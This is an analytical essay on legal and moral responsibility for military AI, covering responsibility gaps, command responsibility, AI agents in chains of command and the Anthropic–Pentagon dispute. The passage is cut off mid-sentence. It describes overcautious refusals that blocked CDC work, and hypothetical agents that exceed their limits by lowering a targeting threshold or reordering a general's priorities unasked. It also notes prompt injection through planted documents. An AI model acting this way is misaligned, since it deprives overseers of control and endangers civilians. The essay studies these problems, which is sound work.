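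The second premise is doubtful because the lift's maker could predict that some passengers would wait too long, though not this particular delay. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it does not guarantee against errors, but people are often responsible for risks whose exact outcome they cannot predict. A gunner who knows that one shell in fifty lands 300 metres off target is responsible for firing beside a village, even without knowing which shell will stray.

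### Programmer, commander and machine

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies the problem to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers after they have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame.

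The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. They may not be responsible if they warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, or if the machine learned from experience and acted in a way they did not expect. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate, because whoever sends a weapon into battle accepts the risk that it will go wrong. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning holds for existing weapons, as it does for artillery. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence the choice without determining it, and at some point blaming the commander becomes unfair.

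Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because we can only hold something responsible if we can punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that no foreseeable machine will have. The closest comparison is with child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them "like vermin", and concludes that using such machines would be wrong.

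Sparrow's argument depends on the machine making real choices. He would treat a merely unpredictable machine much like artillery, so an opaque image classifier creates no responsibility gap of this kind. It is less clear whether an agent that sets its own subgoals creates one, because philosophers disagree about what counts as a choice.

Human approval does not fully resolve Sparrow's concern about who is responsible. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to shoot, but if the marks are wrong, it is unclear how much of the blame is the pilot's.

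### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology. Filler compares trusting an algorithm unquestioningly to ordering an attack based on an unverified report. Wood and Rebera likewise note that using an unpredictable system can be negligent if its users can foresee the danger. In that case, not knowing what the system will do is part of the users' fault and does not excuse them.

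This is convincing when the people who deployed the system ignored a serious risk, but less so when they tested it carefully, had good grounds to expect fewer civilian deaths than with human analysts, and were unlucky. In that case there may be no one to blame, as with many accidents.

Filler's main example is a US Navy captain who is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The navy removes the captain because command includes responsibility for building a crew that can act safely without constant supervision. But an armed force may reasonably remove an officer on grounds that would be far too weak to convict them of a crime such as manslaughter.

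*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) proposes that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a machine does. A general who accepted it would have a strong reason to demand good tests, and victims would know whom to approach. If something went wrong, the general could resign or apologise. But agreeing in advance to take the blame does not make someone guilty of a crime they neither intended nor foresaw.

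### Too many responsible people

Other writers think responsibility is shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute it. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people.

Kiener means a kind of responsibility called strict moral answerability. A person has it if they caused some harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who carefully follows every rule and still runs over a child owes the parents an explanation, and perhaps an apology, but does not deserve punishment. If AI drives the lorry, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have to answer for their part.

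This is a good account of what the families of the dead are owed, in Minab or elsewhere. But it does not fill Matthias's gap, which also concerns blame and legal liability. Ten people may each have to explain themselves without any deserving blame. With so many people involved, each can also give a truthful explanation that points to someone else.

### Control gaps

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) denies that responsibility gaps exist. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) later set out the argument. A responsibility gap would mean that blame is fitting but nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. The definition therefore contradicts itself.

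They think people see responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. The harm may have been an accident that was nobody's fault, or someone may be indirectly to blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but could have decided earlier not to drive. With an autonomous machine, the designers, manufacturers or regulators may be indirectly to blame.

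In their view, the real problem is a control gap, where a machine's actual control over its behaviour "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate". In other words, the machine exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable. Those who build and regulate it have a duty to close the gap, for example through safety engineering or meaningful human control.

The logical argument succeeds partly because of how it defines a gap. Sparrow can avoid the contradiction and make the same complaint by saying that it is wrong to kill people when nobody is answerable for their deaths, whether or not blame would be fitting. The practical advice is stronger because an army can look for a control gap before anyone dies, whereas an argument about blame usually begins afterwards. But an army needs tests to measure the gap, and tests are weakest for an opaque model with many uses.

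### Four kinds of legal responsibility

The law has several ways to respond to an unlawful attack, and they require different kinds of proof.

| Kind | Who answers | What the other side must show | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | A person | A crime, usually including a guilty state of mind | Prison |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | Neglect of duty or disobedience | A reprimand, loss of command or, in serious cases, a court martial |
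| State responsibility | A state | A breach of international law by its armed forces or officials | A duty to stop and to repair the harm, including by compensation |
| Supplier liability | A company | Usually a broken contract, negligence or a defective product, depending on national law | Damages or loss of the contract |

The same conduct can lead to one kind of responsibility and not another. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that a commander may violate the law of war without committing a crime that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can try. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, does not affect the responsibility of states. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, each state party is responsible for everything done by members of its armed forces.

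Suppliers often have more protection. In the United States, for example, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* shields military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of that the government did not. It is uncertain how a court would apply the first condition to a trained model, since no specification describes what its weights do.

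### Command responsibility, element by element

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces how this doctrine developed into Article 28 of the Rome Statute. The article, as published by the International Criminal Court, requires a prosecutor to prove several things about a military commander.

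The first is effective control over the forces that committed the crimes. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC's trial judges described this as the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. They listed signs of it, such as the power to issue orders, discipline or replace members of the force, and withdraw troops from the fighting.

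The commander must also have known, or in the circumstances "should have known", that the forces were committing crimes or were about to. Civilian superiors face a looser standard and are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A document from the International Criminal Court notes that the negotiators of Additional Protocol I had abandoned the phrase "should have known", but the drafters of Article 28 used it from the beginning.

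Finally, the commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them for investigation, and the crimes must have resulted from a failure to exercise proper control. A commander need not take every conceivable measure. In 2018 the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Bemba, partly because they found serious errors in how the trial judges had assessed the measures he took.

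Suppose soldiers in a battalion are murdering prisoners, and their commander reads a report of the murders, has the power to stop them and does nothing. This case meets all the elements of command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. If an autonomous weapon kills the prisoners instead, the first element is hard to establish, because Article 28 concerns crimes committed by "forces".

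*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that the doctrine of command responsibility can cover such systems. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) reports its argument that a human's control over an autonomous weapon resembles a commander's control over soldiers, since people can direct the weapon, limit it to an area or withdraw it from battle.

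Spadaro replies that people can do all this with any weapon, including a missile, which nobody considers a subordinate. Several of the signs of control in the Bemba case, such as promotion, discipline and shared ideology, apply only to people. Unlike weapons, the soldiers a commander trains also have common sense and can fear punishment.

Even if a court accepted the weapon as a subordinate, it would still have to find that the weapon committed a crime. The ICC can try only human beings, and a weapon cannot have the guilty state of mind that a war crime requires. Judges also could not stretch the definition of "forces" to include weapons, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Spadaro therefore has the better argument under the Statute's present text.

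A prosecutor might instead treat the weapon's human operator as the subordinate. This works if the operator knowingly attacked civilians and the commander let it happen. But an operator who honestly believed the target was military probably committed no crime for which the commander could answer. Spadaro still finds the doctrine of command responsibility useful as a guide to what commanders must do to prevent crimes by people who use autonomous weapons.

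### Intent and knowledge

Article 30 of the Rome Statute usually requires the person who commits a crime to act with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, they must mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Being aware that it might occur is generally not enough.

A mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the required state of mind. An officer who attacks a bus honestly believing it carries soldiers has therefore not intentionally attacked civilians, even if the officer was careless. Some other courts have required less than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

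Some lawyers want strict liability, under which a court could convict without proof of intent. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) reject this as the solution in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*. Strict liability would make convictions easier, but a court could also convict an officer of a war crime even if the officer had taken every reasonable precaution. Compensation from the state does not require anyone to be guilty of a crime, so it is a better remedy when no individual is seriously at fault.

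### What a commander may rely on

A commander cannot personally check every piece of equipment. *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) considers how far this excuse extends to opaque AI. It is a set of ten questions and thoughts by William Boothby, a retired senior lawyer in Britain's Royal Air Force, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point.

It is unclear whether an attack process can count as discriminating between soldiers and civilians if nobody can explain its results, and whether good test results can replace an explanation. A system may give correct answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could be disastrous in battle. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise military lorries by the mud on them, then misidentify a muddy civilian lorry as military.

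Boothby leaves the main questions open, but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with the required level depending on the task and the consequences of failure. This seems sensible, because human judgement is often opaque too. However, Boothby notes that people can usually identify a human mistake and learn from it, which may be impossible with an AI system.

Commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons and related systems issued to them comply with the law, as long as they stay within the limits set by the legal review and the instructions for use. Boothby thinks this probably also applies to AI that supports human decisions. This assumption is fair to commanders, but it makes the review and the instructions far more important, because if they are vague, a commander may be following them even though nobody has considered the actual risk.

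### The convoy

Carroll asks in The Forge who would be responsible if an autonomous drone mistook a civilian convoy for a military target. The answer depends heavily on the details, so the following hypothetical case is set in the army of a state that belongs to the ICC and is party to Additional Protocol I.

An agent merges drone video, radar tracks and patrol reports. Under its instructions, it must nominate a group of vehicles as a target if it is at least 90 per cent confident that they are military, and it may "adjust for poor visibility". One dusty morning, the agent finds a note it saved earlier, which records that dust had lowered its confidence in three groups of vehicles that turned out to be military. It lowers its threshold to 75 per cent and nominates eight lorries at 78 per cent confidence. The screen shows only "military convoy, above threshold". An officer has 90 seconds to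 decide, checks that there are no protected buildings nearby and approves the strike. The lorries were carrying families out of a town, and the strike kills 40 people.

The officer probably committed no crime under the Rome Statute, because the officer honestly believed the convoy was military. Discipline would depend on whether the officer had been trained to ask for the confidence score and had time to do so.

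The case would be harder if the screen had shown 78 per cent and the officer knew that such scores were accurate. That is a 22 per cent chance of attacking civilians. Additional Protocol I says that people count as civilians in cases of doubt, so the attack would probably be unlawful. But knowing of a risk of about one in five is not the same as knowing that civilians will die. If the officer approved 20 such nominations and their errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one civilian group would be

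1 − 0.78²⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

A prosecutor could argue that the officer therefore knew that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the charge concerns one convoy, and that any army that fights long enough can be almost certain it will make some mistake. It is unclear which argument would win.

**The commander** has effective control over the officer, but Article 28 does not apply if the officer committed no crime. The commander could still lose their post for ignoring earlier complaints about odd nominations or for allowing only 90 seconds without good reason.

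**The developer** made two poor decisions. It let the agent change its own threshold, and it left the score off the screen. Ordinary software could have locked the threshold at 90 per cent. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view, this is a control gap for which the developer deserves indirect blame. A conviction at the ICC for assisting a crime is very unlikely, because the help must be given for the purpose of facilitating the crime. The victims or the army might have a civil claim, depending on the contract and national law.

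**The testers** may have run the agent with empty notes, so it never had a reason to change the threshold. If they said so in their report, they did much of their job, but if they certified it for all weather without disclosing this, they were negligent. Boothby wants testers to check whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. That check might miss this problem because the agent was allowed to adjust its threshold, so it was arguably working as designed.

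The procurement official should have asked who could change the threshold and whether the officer would know if it changed. The official bears more of the blame if the army chose the simpler screen to speed up approvals.

**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible. It answers for the official who chose the screen, the officer who used it and the testers who worked for the state, so a claim against it can combine failures too small to convict any one person. The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The state could argue that everyone took all feasible precautions, but that defence is weak if showing one more number would have revealed the danger. The victims' families may still have no court that can hear their claim, in which case compensation depends on whether the government is willing to pay.

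### The same agent, certified for a different task

Now suppose the army had certified the agent only to warn its own patrols about vehicles on the road ahead. Lowering the threshold in dust is sensible for that job, because a false alarm only sends the patrol on a short detour. Headquarters later starts using the same warnings as a list of targets, so a false alarm can now kill people, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

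The developer and testers have a much better defence if they clearly stated the permitted use and the user went beyond it, or in Matthias's terms, beyond the operating manual. Boothby writes that further legal advice is necessary if the intended circumstances or manner of use change, so the commander cannot assume the system is lawful for its new task. Filler makes a similar point about an algorithm trained in cities and used in the countryside. If it flags ordinary rural behaviour as hostile, the fault lies with the person who relied on its certification without considering the new setting.

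Most of the blame therefore moves to whoever approved the new use. The officer who approved the strike may still be innocent if nobody passed on the limits of the certificate. Misuse of a certified system is evidence that the person who approved the new use was careless or reckless, but it does not by itself prove intent under Article 30. The evidence of intent would be much stronger if that person had used the agent despite a tester's warning that it would regularly mark civilian lorries as military.

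Someone usually has to rewire or reprogram older equipment to give it a new task, which leaves a record of the decision. But a staff officer can give a general-purpose model a new task by typing "now rank these as targets". Other officers may copy the request until it becomes routine, though nobody approved it. The commander is then responsible for failing to control how the staff used the model, but that is much more likely to be a disciplinary matter than a war crime.

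### Australia's missing standard

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development forum, argues that officers do not yet know what standard they will have to meet. Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires lawful use and proportionate controls, but according to the article, published doctrine does not specify what a commander must do before approving a target that AI has recommended.

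The article describes a commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's model at 2.47 a.m., with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or their own applies, and has to invent a procedure on the spot. The strike goes well, but the article attributes this to luck.

The law already requires the commander to act reasonably, distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions. A published procedure would make it easier to judge what was reasonable, and would protect an officer who followed it. The article suggests several procedures that units could try:

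- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and a warning about doubtful data. The commander acknowledges each before approving.
- The legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not depend on the AI.
- A second person must approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians.
- The unit keeps a record of the model, its score and the checks, and reviews it after the strike.

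The article also proposes that the armed forces consider a new legal review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. This proposal would cover a change of supplier or version, but not an agent that changes its own notes.

Filler warns against confusing a record of how a system reached its output with accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. A perfect log of the convoy strike would show when and why the agent lowered its threshold, but it would not settle whether the officer should have asked.

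Hearing the score of 78 per cent read out would have helped the officer in the convoy case, who might then have remembered that the limit was 90 per cent. Asking for independent evidence would have helped more, since the officer had only the agent's conclusion. But finding that evidence could easily take longer than 90 seconds, and the procedure would then have to let the officer wait or refuse.

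## Who gives the orders: commanders, AI agents and suppliers

Responsibility for a strike is easier to trace when everyone knows who ordered it. An AI agent makes it harder to tell who did, because the agent rewrites orders as it passes them on. The company that trained the agent's model also has some influence, since its training affects which orders the model will carry out, and its contract may restrict which orders users can give.

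### How an order changes on the way down

Suppose a general types to a planning agent, "Keep the port open until the aid ships have unloaded." The order might change like this:

1. The general puts an aim into words and leaves out what seems obvious, such as that the dockers live in the town and have to get to work.
2. The agent interprets the words. It takes "open" to mean that ships can reach the piers.
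3. It splits the goal into smaller ones: guard the channel, guard the piers, keep the port road clear.
4. It hands each smaller goal to another agent as a sentence of ordinary text.
5. The agent in charge of the road tells a battalion to stop all civilian traffic.

The dockers cannot get to work, so the ships stay full. Each step was a fairly reasonable interpretation of the one before, and no agent disobeyed.

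Human staffs make this kind of mistake too. Western armies guard against it by including the intent of higher commanders in written orders, so a battalion commander who read "until the aid ships have unloaded" might ask how the dockers would get in. Software could do the same by attaching the general's original sentence to every order that follows from it. This would take almost no effort, but it helps only if someone further down the chain of command compares the order with that sentence.

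An AI agent may also take orders from outside the chain of command. A captain can tell an order from an enemy leaflet, but a language model receives the general's order and every document it retrieves as one long text. Richard and colleagues cite research in which models treated malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents as commands. An enemy who plants a file stating that the port no longer matters may be able to change the plan without breaking into the software.

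Alliances add a further difficulty. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, several allies connect their national systems to a single coalition agent, although each country has its own rules for using force and its own officials who must approve it. Connecting a system changes who passes information and tasks to whom, even though it looks like a technical job, possibly without any national authority's agreement. If one country's aircraft are available "only with the minister's approval" and the coalition agent summarises this as "available on request", another country's planners may build an attack around aircraft they cannot use.

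### Initiative or insubordination

In a short case titled "Initiative or insubordination", Richard and colleagues describe a system that coordinates a campaign across the strategic, operational and tactical levels of command. The system turns broad objectives into specific guidance, allocates resources, and alerts higher headquarters to events on the ground. It also reorders priorities as the situation changes, without being asked.

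Suppose this system is running the defence of the port, and one morning it moves the port from first priority to second and puts a coastal road first. The new list of priorities doesn't show why. The system may have responded to new radar tracks of landing craft heading for the road, which is the sort of initiative the army wanted. Or it may have treated the general's order as complete once the first of four ships had unloaded.

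Reordering priorities is part of control, so the system now makes decisions that officers used to make, although nobody chose to give it that authority.

The change also spreads to lower headquarters. If a corps has three divisions, each with three brigades of three battalions, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 headquarters below the corps. In a human chain of command, an officer at each level reads the new order and may object. If agents pass it down, all 39 may have new tasks before anyone at the top notices that the port is now second.

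"Insubordination" is not quite the right word for the bad case, because it means understanding an order and choosing to disobey it. A captain who misreads an order has made a mistake, and a commander would retrain that captain but discipline an insubordinate one. With the agent, the general must first decide whether to keep the change, and may have only minutes to do so.

The staff could rerun the system from the same starting point without the radar tracks. If the port still drops to second place, the tracks were probably not the reason. But an agent's results vary from run to run, so the staff would need several reruns and a saved copy of the agent's memory from before the change. Asking a captain why they left the port is much quicker, though captains don't always answer honestly.

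A simpler remedy is to let the system propose a new order of priorities but allow only the officer who set the old one to change it. Ordinary software can enforce this because "the port stays first until the general changes it" is an exact rule. But waiting for approval takes time, and if the landing craft are real and the general is asleep, the road may fall before the priorities are changed.

It is unclear how often agents drift from their goals in this way. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or during long tasks, but none took place in a military command system.

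### Agents as subordinates

Mission command already lets subordinates depart from a plan when doing so serves the plan's purpose, so it may seem an obvious model for AI agents. Nichols (2026) argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that the Pentagon should stop treating agents as tools and organise them under commanders, who would test them on real tasks, give them a clear intent and accept the risk.

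Nichols's evidence comes from a hobby in which dozens of agents on computers in a Maryland basement look for underpriced AI hardware. The agents work within Nichols's intent even when Nichols is unreachable. This shows that agents can work usefully under mission command when a mistake means a bad deal on a graphics card. It is much weaker evidence about missions where mistakes kill people and an enemy is trying to cause them.

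Shared training helps make mission command possible between people. Two officers from the same staff college probably mean the same thing by "secure the village". A model may have been trained on more doctrine than either officer has read, but its abilities are uneven. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to qualify agents task by task, but this would not cover tasks that nobody foresaw.

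Nichols suggests that commanders build trust in AI agents by watching how the agents perform when cut off from their headquarters. This could work for an agent that stays the same, but the Pentagon wants to install new models soon after their release, and six months of good work by one model is poor evidence of how its replacement will perform.

Soldiers also have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a captain who misuses the freedom that mission command provides can be removed from command or imprisoned. An AI agent has no legal duties and cannot be punished in these ways. Nichols accepts that commanders do not transfer their answerability to an agent when they give it orders, and concludes that they must own all the risk.

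Punishment is partly a means to better behaviour, and engineers can correct an agent more directly. A correction can reach every copy of a model at once, while punishing one captain may teach the others nothing. But punishment is also part of a bargain in which subordinates receive freedom and answer for how they use it. An agent can't answer for its actions in this way, so the commander remains answerable for how it uses its freedom. This is a good reason to give an agent less freedom than an equally capable captain.

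### Why the supplier has a say

Nichols also wants units to run models they control. That control matters little for a single-task tool, because the design fixes its limits. A munition that homes in on radar signals cannot pick out a lorry with no transmitter, whatever the sales contract permits, and the army can confirm this before buying it.

A general-purpose model can do far more than any one customer needs, so its maker sets some of the limits in other ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three for Anthropic's Claude:

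- Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably.
- Safeguards around the commercial model detect activity that the company considers harmful, and can sometimes intervene. The version for national security users, Claude Gov, has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot change what the model does.
- A usage policy forbids certain uses. The Pentagon's version permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

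The usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the military was using Claude.

An army can read and renegotiate a contract, but it cannot tell how a model was trained by inspecting its weights. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency. A court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or carelessness. Limits set for the general public had apparently blocked legitimate work by experts, who learned of the limits only when the model refused their prompts.

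If the army ran the model on its own computers, as Nichols wants, the supplier could not withdraw it, but the model would still reflect the choices the supplier made in training.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over Anthropic's usage policy. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

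On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

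Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence.

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3. He based it on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

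Hegseth had relied on two laws, which, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, meant two separate lawsuits:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law on national security systems, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | A federal district court | A panel of three federal appeals judges |
| Early ruling | March 26: the judge temporarily blocked the designation | April 8: the judges refused to suspend the designation |
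| Main ruling | August 27: the designation was unlawful | September 25: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system.

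The appeals judges in Washington gave more weight to Hegseth's judgement. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk in the continued use of Claude, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

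Lin ruled against the much wider ban, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems because the rulings concern different laws. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal her decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the other case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that they would probably agree, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

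### Who may set limits on lawful use

The government's main argument is that an elected president should command the armed forces, not the unelected head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael later testified that in a December meeting the company's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If an officer had to call a supplier for permission during an attack, the company would in effect be part of the chain of command. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

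Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. This worry is reasonable for a general-purpose model, because many units may rely on it before someone discovers that a new use breaks the contract.

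Anthropic argued that it based its limits on what it knew about its product. It did not think Claude could yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it should be able to say so, just as a ladder maker should be able to say that its ladder will break under 200 kilograms. This argument is strong for weapons but weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. That may be true, but how far a state may watch its citizens is a political question on which an AI company has no special authority.

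Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department wanted neither of the forbidden uses, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted what it wanted to do at the time. The dispute was mostly about who would decide on such uses in future, when the department or the technology might have changed.

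Michael also warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic might disable or alter during a battle. But Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

The appeals judges raised a stronger version of this argument. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the fear of a real-time kill switch and said that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the main issue was trust, and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A supplier that cannot alter the installed model still trains the next one, and the Pentagon's tests might miss something hidden in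 it. That risk is a good reason to test every supplier's models strictly. It justifies singling out Anthropic only if the company is less trustworthy than its rivals, and a firm that states its limits openly during negotiations seems unlikely to sabotage its models.

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Having several suppliers gives each one less power over the military, but staff must then learn how several models interpret the same order.

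### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed a directive on AI in national security on June 5, while the lawsuits were under way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

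These rules work well for a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle. They fit the Anthropic dispute less well, because a contract that forbids a use does not give the company the power to prevent that use.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum separately for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum settles who controls an installed system but not who decides which uses are lawful. The company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress could decide, and Nguyen wants Congress to do it. Leaving the decision to Congress is the best answer to both sides' democratic arguments, because a law would bind the Pentagon without giving any company a veto.

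The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" at every level of command. In context, this refers to their obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. A commander's liability for an unlawful strike still depends on military and international law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, welcomes the emphasis on human accountability and thinks it largely continues the Biden administration's policy, but he doubts that many people will trust this White House to apply it.

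The memorandum also orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It does not define "respect", which could mean only that a system takes orders from authorised users alone, or could also require it to leave decisions to the officers with the authority to make them. The system that demoted the port would meet the first requirement but not the second.

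The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. If the staff notice that the port is now second and move it back, the system is controllable. It is steerable only if they can get it to pursue what the general wanted in the first place. Controllability is easier to check, but it depends on someone noticing a problem in time.

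### Autonomous Warfare Command

The chain of command for autonomous systems may soon include another headquarters. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the US military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Under the plan, people would still command the autonomous systems.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon has approved the command's mission, which is to work with the armed services and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to deliver lasting combat power. The command should begin limited operations by October 1, and the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational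 change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will set up its own component of the command.

The extent of the new command's authority is still uncertain. In the United States, the services normally recruit, train and equip forces, while combatant commands direct them in operations. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" as well, and officials are due to discuss these with Congress by the end of December. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth could delegate the authorities he already has.

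The Pentagon has not announced who would direct the drones in a battle. Suppose the new command supplies a swarm to the admiral in charge of the Pacific, and the command's engineers have set the swarm to keep attacking if it loses contact. The admiral would order the attack, but if the radio failed, the swarm would continue because of the engineers' setting. Both headquarters would need to know about the setting and agree on who may change it. One command for all such systems could make that easier, because the admiral would have a single place to ask.

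### Should an AI refuse an unlawful order?

In March 1968, US soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, said he had been following orders, but a court martial convicted him of murder. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and helped evacuate them. An army that replaces soldiers with AI agents must decide whether to make those agents capable of a refusal like Thompson's.

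The best argument for doing so is that unlawful orders usually need many people to carry them out. Suppose an order to fire on a peaceful crowd needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is

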